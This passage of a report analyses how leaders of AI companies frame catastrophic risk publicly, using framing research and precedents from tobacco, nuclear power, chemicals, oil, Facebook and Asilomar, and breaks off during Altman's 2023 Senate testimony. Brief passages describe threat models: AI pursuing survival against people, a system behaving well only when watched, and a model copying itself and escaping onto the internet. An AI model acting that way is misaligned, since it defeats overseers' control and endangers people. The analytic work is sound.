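# How the leaders of frontier AI companies describe catastrophic risk to the public, and why

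## What a frame is and how a public message about risk can be analysed

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Since 2014 the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have talked about this risk to the public, legislators and investors. Some emphasise engineered diseases and machines that nobody can switch off, others emphasise cures and abundance, and the same person has sometimes done both. Researchers who study political communication call this choice of what to emphasise a frame.

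Five company leaders do most of the public talking about AI risk. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. All three were due at the G7 summit of June 2026, according to *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Elon Musk runs xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX and then changed its name, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Their companies are frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. People take the leaders' words seriously partly because the leaders know things about those models that outsiders cannot check, so someone who reads only a chief executive's essay has to take much of it on trust. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusually wide access to Anthropic's internal data when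 it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reports that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions it flagged.

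### Entman's four functions

Most researchers start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), where to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A speaker can make a fact salient by putting it first, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Salience also depends on what readers already believe. They can remember a single remark deep in a text if it fits their beliefs, and miss a point the writer makes five times if it doesn't.

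The selected facts can serve four purposes: defining a problem, identifying its cause, supporting a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters presented certain civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence may serve several of these purposes, though many sentences serve none, and a frame can lack one of the four.

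What a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they say. According to Entman, American leaders tacitly agreed before the 1991 Gulf War not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage therefore reported a real dispute between only two remedies, going to war soon or trying sanctions first, with war likely later. People who wanted negotiation got little coverage and won few supporters, so leaders felt no pressure to consider other options. Similarly, two AI executives can sincerely disagree about which agency should test the next model without either mentioning the option of not training it.

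### The same facts reworded, or different facts

The word "framing" covers two different things. In equivalence framing, the speaker words the same facts differently. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students in Stanford and British Columbia a problem in which a disease will probably kill 600 people and the government must choose between two programmes. The first group, of 152, read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The second group, of 155, read about the same programmes described by deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, and under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

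| Description | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, and so are B and D. All four have the same expected result, since a third of 600 is 200. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less felt value than the one before, so if v is that value, v(200) is greater than ⅓ × v(600), and people prefer the certain option. Each further death likewise adds a little less felt badness, so 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. People also tend to give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which strengthens both preferences.

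Emphasis framing works by stressing different facts. In an example from Brugman (2025), *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, one politician discusses families who lose their homes in terms of a child's right to safe housing, and another talks about what emergency shelters cost. The effect on opinion can be large. Entman cites survey work by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

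Nearly all public messages about AI are of this second kind. A leader who talks about curing cancer and one who talks about engineered viruses are describing different possible outcomes, not rewording the same number. Exceptions are rare because executives seldom give figures precise enough to reword. "A one in ten chance of disaster" is logically equivalent to "a nine in ten chance that we come through". A constant risk of 1 per cent a year is likewise equivalent to a risk of about 9.6 per cent over a decade, though the ten-year figure sounds much worse.

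This distinction affects what a critic can fairly say. The students in the disease experiment were inconsistent as a group, because only the wording had changed. People who grow hopeful after hearing about cures and people who grow afraid after hearing about viruses have received different information, and both may be reasoning well. For that reason, some scholars want to drop emphasis frames from framing research. Brugman reports their argument that the effects are hard to separate from those of priming (bringing one consideration to mind) and agenda setting (making an issue seem important). The objection seems right, but politicians and executives do more than reword, and a method that ignored the rest would tell us very little about them. Most research has studied emphasis frames anyway. They made up about nine in ten frames in the review of political framing experiments that Brugman summarises.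 Equivalence frames can also give an audience different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, when "one-third oppose it" was available, has probably revealed which side the speaker is on.

### Dread, familiarity and the demand for rules

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews studies in which ordinary people rated dozens of hazards, including nuclear power, on many characteristics. The ratings could mostly be reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if people felt they had no control over it and thought it could kill many at once. It scored high on unfamiliarity if they saw it as new, hard to observe and slow to show its harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Experts' ratings of risk, by contrast, stayed close to the number of deaths they expected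 in a year.

Dread predicted the wish for regulation better than unfamiliarity did, but unfamiliarity mattered more for how people reacted to bad news. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, whereas a small accident in a poorly understood system can look like a warning of much worse to come.

A gradualist message is a public claim that advanced AI will arrive in steps small enough for society to adapt to. If Slovic's pattern holds, such a message could lower the demand for regulation in two ways. Comparing AI with the smartphone or the steam engine makes it feel familiar. Talk of small steps also suggests that people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, which restores some sense of control and so reduces dread. An executive who stresses mass death and escaped machines should have the opposite effect. Both predictions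 need testing.

All of this is still a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Slovic compared different hazards, and it doesn't follow that one speech can greatly change how people see a single hazard. Someone who has already heard that AI might cause extinction may not care much that it would happen gradually. Gradualism might even raise regulatory appetite (how much binding regulation the public and legislators want), because rules look more workable when there is time to write them. Alarm can also make people fatalistic. The relevant polls, experiments and votes come later in the report.

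### Six questions, tried on a chemical plant

To compare messages fairly, a reader has to ask the same questions of each one. Counting hopeful and fearful words is not enough. Entman criticised content analysts for adding up positive and negative statements as if all were equally important, when they should have examined how the prominent ones fit together. Four of the six coding questions used here follow his functions of a frame: what the problem is, what causes it, whom the speaker holds responsible, and what remedy the speaker proposes.

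The other two questions suit this subject in particular: how fast change will come, and who should decide. The expected speed of change affects dread, as above, and also whether a legislature could act in time. Speakers can disagree about who should decide even when they agree on everything else. Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, described technology leaders as split over who should regulate advanced AI. In the same month, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman and Amodei both said that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei wanted governments to help the labs agree on limits, while Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law.

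An invented example shows how to use these questions. A chemical company is about to open a plant near a small town. The plant has a single large chlorine tank, which the company chose because it was cheaper and will fill in March. It also has several production units, which the company will open one by one over six years. If the tank burst on a still night, the gas could kill 300 people. The company's engineers put the chance of this at one in 10,000 a year, and nobody outside the company has checked that figure. The company has handled chlorine on the site next door since 1961 without a death. Its press office drafts two statements.

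> We have worked with chlorine in this valley since 1961 and have never lost a life. The new plant will open in stages over six years, so our crews can learn each unit before they start the next. Small leaks come from worn valves, and our inspectors will test every valve every week.

> If our tank burst on a still night, the gas could kill 300 people. Our engineers think the chance is one in 10,000 a year, but nobody else has checked their calculations. We chose one large tank because it was cheaper. We plan to fill it in March, and we want the county to inspect it first and have the power to keep it empty.

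| Question | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Small leaks | A burst tank that could kill 300 people |
| What causes it? | Worn valves | A single large tank, chosen to save money |
| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Nobody for the hazard; inspectors for catching leaks | The company, which chose the tank |
| What remedy? | Weekly valve tests | Inspection before filling, with a power to refuse |
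| How fast will change come? | In stages, over six years | All at once, in March |
| Who should decide? | Not stated | The county |

Every sentence in both drafts is true, but somebody who saw only the second would want a county inspector before March, while somebody who saw only the first would have no particular reason to want one. Their answers on speed differ even though both describe the real schedule, because the plant arrives over six years but most of the danger arrives on the day the company fills the tank. The second draft omits the 65 years without a death, which are decent evidence about how the company works. The first draft has nothing under "who should decide", and a coder should record that as a finding, because a company that does not raise the question keeps the decision for itself.

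### What reading a text cannot settle

Coding of this sort describes the content of a message but does not measure the hazard. Engineers have to estimate the chance that the tank bursts, and the more frightening statement may well be the more accurate one. Coders also have to use judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether the first draft holds anybody responsible.

Finding a frame in a text also doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. Salience depends on the reader as well as the text, and Entman warned that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence what its audience thinks. To measure influence, researchers have to ask people, ideally after giving different groups different messages, as some have now done with AI. The answers still depend on how the question is framed. Entman imagined an issue that wins 40, 50 or 60 per cent approval depending on which of three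 frames the pollster uses, and he saw no neutral way to decide which figure was the public's real opinion. A poll that finds strong support for regulating AI therefore needs the same caution as a speech, because its questions also frame the issue.

Sincerity is even harder to judge. A frightened manager might have written the second chemical statement, but so might one who expected county inspections to ruin a smaller competitor. Occasionally an outsider can compare a company's public account with its private one. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR a private version, along with other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning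 threshold. People can disagree about this in good faith, so the comparison does not show that anyone was insincere. The same executive's statements to investors, whom the law forbids a company to mislead, are probably a better guide, as are the company's later actions.

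## How earlier industries spoke about the dangers of their products, 1954 to 2021

Outsiders can compare what cigarette and oil companies said in public with what their staff believed, because internal papers came out, mostly decades later, through lawsuits, journalists and sometimes the companies themselves. The nuclear power, chemical and social media industries are useful mainly for what they show about promises, voluntary codes and requests for regulation.

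### Tobacco's Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers and tobacco growers' associations ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They aimed it at an estimated 43 million people, according to lawsuit papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. Experiments on mice had recently linked cigarettes with cancer. In the text reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the sponsors accepted that qualified doctors had done these experiments and that nobody should lightly dismiss serious research. But they said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

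The six coding questions fit this case well. The sponsors described the problem as a frightening theory, said the cause of lung cancer was unknown, and blamed nobody. Their remedy was more research, under a committee that the industry would set up. They also said that critics had blamed tobacco for almost every disease over the past 300 years and later dropped the charges, which suggested there was no hurry. They did not mention new government rules.

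Some people inside the tobacco companies already thought differently. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, though he called the animal tests inconclusive. By 1962 his colleague Alan Rodgman considered the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming. An industry lawyer later said that many executives in 1953 sincerely expected the charges to collapse, which is plausible for that year but less so for each year after it. In 1994 company heads were still telling Congress that smoking had not been proved to cause cancer. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law, and in 2009 the appeals court agreed that they had acted "with intent to deceive" (quoted in Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009, *Compromise or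 Capitulation?*). Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which first appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

Regulation began after the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Cigarette makers feared that the states and the Federal Trade Commission would each demand different warnings, so they asked Congress for federal preemption, a law that would override state laws on the same subject. In 1965 Congress gave them much of what they wanted by requiring a mild caution on every packet and barring any authority from requiring other health statements there. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) adds that Congress barred the Commission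 from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. Congress then strengthened the packet warning and stopped the states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

The companies also benefited from rules that seemed to hurt them. When Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1970, broadcasters no longer had to run free anti-smoking messages to balance them. According to Glantz and colleagues, those messages had influenced people more than the advertisements had, and the industry wanted them off the air.

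By the late 1990s Philip Morris, the market leader, was fighting the Food and Drug Administration in court over its authority to regulate tobacco. But a 1999 presentation inside the company called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions, as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* shows. Philip Morris and public health groups then spent months negotiating a bill to give the agency that authority, and both supported it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Congress passed a version in 2009. Glantz and colleagues opposed the compromise because they thought almost any such law would help the market leader by freezing the market. They also objected to new limits on what states could require of the product itself. But Congress also gave the agency power to reduce nicotine and gave the states back some control over advertising,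 so a law that suited the largest firm could still be better for the public than no law.

### Nuclear power's promise and its worst case

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he predicted much longer lives and the end of great famines. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss presented the electricity claim as a personal prediction, and power companies disliked it. The president of one Ohio utility called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even so, people often remember the claim as the nuclear industry's promise.

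The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it was surprisingly open at first. In 1957 it published a study of the worst accident its scientists thought credible at a large reactor. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, but could not properly estimate how likely this was. Years later Time magazine judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. Also in 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident.

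The Commission ordered an update in 1964, hoping to answer its critics. Reactors had grown, so the results were worse, with 45,000 deaths in the new estimate, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Commission also hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor concluded from very little data that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could still mean two a year. The campaign group WISE International, which opposes nuclear power, says the Commission held back the update for eight years, until critics forced its release in 1973 with a freedom of information request.

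In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny. Its *Attitudes and Practices* concluded that after years without evidence of injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction", and that this explained why many key precautions were missing. The commission did not describe a conspiracy to hide a known danger. A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare accidents than about ordinary ones. If the true rate were one major accident in 500 reactor-years, an industry would have about a 55 per cent chance of operating for 300 reactor-years without one, since (499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

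The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for a new regulator to set strict standards. The members also wanted the industry to set and police higher standards of its own, because obeying rules does not guarantee safety. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to set and enforce those higher standards.

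### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Inspectors from the American parent company had reported serious safety concerns at the plant in 1982. The disaster damaged every chemical company's reputation, because most people did not distinguish between firms. Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

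The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures firms had to have but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a firm could in theory comply by using less office paper. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own compliance, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

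King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They had data on toxic emissions because Congress passed a law in 1986, in response to the Bhopal disaster, that made factories report them. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. For each plant, they added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how dirty each plant was relative to its peers by subtracting the emissions predicted for its size and type from its actual emissions.

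Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter model relied only on the few firms that joined or left, so it is a weak test. The results are good evidence that membership brought no visible improvement in emissions, though they only weakly support the claim that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the data did not cover worker accidents or emergency planning.

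The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A spokesman could therefore have truthfully said that Responsible Care members were polluting much less than before, and most listeners would have credited the programme.

King and Lenox thought the chemical industry's trade association had been protecting the industry's reputation more than the air and water. Fishermen who share a fishery lose their catch if they overfish, but a trade association can help its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". They contrasted the association with the nuclear institute, which Joseph Rees had studied and considered highly successful. The institute's few members competed little, and a government regulator backed it. It twice passed its own findings to the regulator, which in one case shut a plant down. The chemical industry later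 accepted some of the criticism, and by 2002 it had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### ExxonMobil's two audiences

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon had known about global warming for decades while casting doubt on it in public. The company denied suppressing research, pointed to more than 50 scientific papers by its staff and invited people to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, coded 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, including 36 paid opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times. For each document, they judged whether the writer accepted that warming was real and caused by people. One of them coded every document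 and the other independently coded a random sample of 36 documents. They agreed on 93 per cent of the judgements.

| Kind of document | Dates | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 1982–2014 | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 1977–1995 | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 1989–2004 | 26 of 36 | 12% |

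Of the advertisements that took a position on climate change, 81 per cent expressed only doubt. In 1997, two years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had found a discernible human influence on the climate, Mobil told readers that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil".

In calculating the 80 per cent figure for internal documents, Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about human responsibility in those from 1995 or earlier, because scientists then still had good reason for them. Without this allowance, only 17 per cent of the internal documents simply accepted human-caused warming, and 61 per cent mixed acceptance with doubt. The company's private view was therefore less settled than the 80 per cent figure suggests, and closer to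 what an honest scientist would have written in 1982. The advertisements are harder to excuse, because they mostly came later, when the science was firmer, and left out nearly everything except the doubt. The gap was also smaller on whether warming would be serious, a question on which only ten peer-reviewed papers took any position.

Another objection is that Mobil ran many of the advertisements before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while most of the internal papers were Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes replied in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that Mobil too had taken part in mainstream climate research, and that both companies had spread doubt.

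*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021) used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 documents. In scientific and internal documents, company staff tended to connect emissions with burning fossil fuels. The advertisements referred much more often to meeting consumers' "demand" for energy, which puts the responsibility on customers, and to climate "risk", which presents an established harm as a possible one. Word counts cannot show why somebody chose a word, and energy demand is a real cause of emissions. But oil companies also influence that demand, and the advertisements said little about this.

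The United States never ratified the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, and a bill to limit emissions died in the Senate in 2010. ExxonMobil announced support for a carbon tax in 2009. In 2021 Greenpeace activists secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive condemned the remarks and said they did not represent the company's position.

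### Facebook asks for rules

In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called in the Washington Post for new internet regulation covering harmful content, elections, privacy and people's right to move their data between services. Facebook then ran advertisements reminding Americans that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet rules in 1996. In March 2021, Zuckerberg gave Congress a more detailed proposal. American platforms are largely immune from lawsuits over what their users post, and he suggested that they keep this immunity only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal material.

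Facebook already had such systems and employed thousands of people to run them, so the rule would have cost it little. A smaller rival might have had to build them from nothing, although Zuckerberg said the standard should depend on a platform's size. His proposal also would not have made a platform liable merely because some illegal posts got through.

Later that year Frances Haugen, a former employee, released thousands of internal documents. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram, which Facebook owns, worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such problems and that much of the research involved small groups. Either way, the company had been studying a harm that was not among Zuckerberg's four topics. Congress had enacted none of his proposals by the end of 2021.

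### Asilomar, where the researchers stopped

Molecular biologists handled a possible danger differently in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Nobody had been hurt, but in July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and researchers largely complied.

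About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart recombinant DNA research. They matched precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, to the estimated danger of each experiment, and agreed to keep postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. Scientists who ignored them could lose federal funding, a penalty from outside the profession. Members of Congress introduced several bills over the next two years, but none passed. The NIH loosened the guidelines as experiments continued without harm.

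The scientists had some self-interest, since many wanted to avoid legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. They also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. But before anyone forced them to, they gave up work they wanted to do, which none of the five industries did.

### Five recurring moves

Companies in the five industries used some or all of five tactics: denying the harm, stressing doubt, shifting responsibility to users, offering to regulate themselves, and asking for rules they prefer. Stressing doubt can help a company shift responsibility. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), a history of tobacco industry tactics, notes that if nobody has proved the harm, a company can say that customers chose to take their chances.

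A company can also make each of these moves in good faith. Science is often uncertain, customers do misuse products, and a chief executive may sincerely want a sensible law. A critic therefore needs more than similar wording to show that an AI company is doing what the earlier industries did.

| Move | Earlier example | Evidence that would show it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Tobacco executives before Congress in 1994 | Internal results showing a danger, dated before a public statement that there is none |
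| Doubt | Mobil's climate advertisements | Staff treat a harm as established in technical work while executives call it unproven in public |
| Shifting responsibility | ExxonMobil on consumer demand | The company blames users for a harm after rejecting a workable fix of its own |
| Self-regulation | Responsible Care | Firms that sign a voluntary code behave no better than others, or drop its promises once they become costly |
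| Preferred rules | The cigarette law of 1965 | A company praises regulation in public but lobbies to weaken it, or backs a federal law mainly because it overrides stronger state ones |

The last row overlaps with regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The best evidence of capture would be successive drafts of a bill, with records of who asked for each change. An executive's request for regulation does not prove capture, and neither does a law that happens to help big firms.

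### How far the comparison holds

Tobacco and oil companies denied or played down harms that their own scientists had found. By 1962, cigarette makers had death rates and laboratory results to explain away. Several AI leaders have instead publicised a harm, human extinction, that had not happened and that nobody could measure. An AI company can conceal a bad test result or an accident, but it cannot have proof that its product will end civilisation. "Denial" therefore does not describe well what these leaders say about extinction, though it might still fit what a company says about smaller harms. ExxonMobil's advertisements used the word "risk" to make a known harm sound hypothetical, whereas AI leaders use it for a catastrophe that is hypothetical.

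A company can also mislead the public by exaggerating a danger, perhaps because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. An AI company would be doing this if its researchers privately thought catastrophe much less likely than its chief executive told the public. Supran and Oreskes compared what one company told different audiences, and their method would detect a gap in either direction. Researchers could apply it to AI companies' technical papers, speeches, lobbying and, now, investor filings.

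Researchers who applied Supran and Oreskes's test to AI companies would find it harder to decide which doubts were reasonable. Supran and Oreskes could use the dates when an international panel of scientists reached its conclusions. No comparable body has settled how likely AI is to cause extinction, so a leader who calls the danger remote and one who calls it urgent may both be honest. The test should work better for harms that people can count, such as fraud or computer break-ins.

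Self-regulation and asking for preferred rules apply most directly to AI, because a company can do either whether its leaders sound calm or frightened. AI companies write their own safety policies, much as chemical firms set their own targets. The results of Responsible Care are a good reason to ask who checks those policies and what happens to a company that breaks them. A leader who has warned of disaster may even find it easier to ask for a particular law, since people will assume the request comes from concern.

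Asilomar looks closer to AI in one way, because scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt. But they were mostly academics, and the pause delayed their research by some months. A company with investors and competitors has much more to lose by stopping, and AI companies have mostly kept building while warning about the risks.

The Atomic Energy Commission may be the closest precedent for an organisation that promotes a technology and also publishes a frightening estimate of its dangers. It published one in 1957 but withheld the results of the next study, which were worse. One candid warning is therefore weak evidence that an organisation will publish later findings.

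## 2014 to 2023: early warnings, the extinction statement and the request for a licence

Before they founded OpenAI, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both warned that AI might end humanity. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and said he was inclined to favour national or international oversight. By August 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, for grants to researchers studying the danger, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

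Mark Zuckerberg thought the fear was misplaced. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has collected executives' statements about extinction, quotes Cade Metz's account of a dinner at which Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to persuade Musk of this. They said that DeepMind's systems could win at Pong but were useless elsewhere. Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it might go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed. According to Metz, Zuckerberg also worried that lawmakers would start to see companies like Facebook as a threat. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and said that people had built aeroplanes first and made them safe afterwards. The comparison only holds if people can still learn from the first serious AI accidents, which was the point in dispute.

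In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Developers give a program a goal, he argued, and programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. Most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and a program with survival as a goal might do better without people. He wrote that a machine could harm people without malice, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. He said he was unsure how fast the technology would develop. Progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

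In the second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. That June he told an interviewer that AI would probably end the world "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

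OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Musk and Altman, and it proposed a different remedy for AI risk. According to Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone" so that no single entity would become vastly more powerful than any human. In the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the plan to sending every household instructions for building an atomic bomb.

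OpenAI gradually became less open. In its charter of April 2018, it said it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published. It also promised that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing and help. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest that November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused the company of stirring up fear for publicity. The lack of strong evidence of misuse fits both their accusation and OpenAI's view that caution gave people time to prepare.

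### The argument for releasing AI in steps

The gradualist message grew out of a defence of releasing products. ChatGPT had been public for three months when Altman published a post on 24 February 2023, a date given by bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and argued roughly as follows:

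1. AGI could bring enormous benefits and serious dangers, and stopping its development for ever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. Powerful AI will make the world change much faster, and people adjust better to many small changes than to one sudden one.
3. A gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules, while the stakes are still fairly low.
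4. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so developers learn more from watching people use real systems than from planning in advance.

OpenAI should therefore release a series of increasingly powerful systems, and so avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

Altman argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, but he did not promise that it would be gradual. In the same post, he expected the final stages to go quickly even if the start was slow, because AGI might speed up its own development. He said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", and suggested that the most advanced labs might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. He also said OpenAI would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, though he gave no test for deciding when they had. The word "gradual" on its own therefore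 makes the post seem much more reassuring than it was. Slides from October 2023 on the website of the US Department of Energy (2023) repeat the passage on a gradual transition almost word for word.

The fourth premise seems the weakest. Developers can learn from a weak model only about problems that weak models have. They can learn from millions of conversations with a chatbot that it invents legal cases, but not how to control a system clever enough to behave well while people are watching.

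Alexander raised another problem in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). If superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) were due in 2043, researchers would have twenty years to learn to control it, but OpenAI was shortening that time by advancing the technology and attracting money. Alexander compared OpenAI's post to a fine statement on climate change from an oil company that keeps pumping oil. Sam Altman had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote. He thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, because there would be less spare computing power for a new system to exploit all at once. Both the loss of research time and the benefit of less spare computing power are plausible, and neither man offered a way to measure which was larger.

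### Altman asks the Senate for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. The transcript is in the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them", although Zuckerberg had asked Congress for new internet rules two years earlier.

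Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had asked the government in writing to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. He had not proposed a new agency. The idea came up in questioning, when Marcus called for a cabinet-level organisation and Senator Graham asked about an agency that could grant a licence and take it away. Altman said he would be enthusiastic. When Senator Kennedy then asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman had three:

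- a new agency to license the most capable AI projects, with the power to withdraw a licence;
- safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts, to check that a model met those standards.

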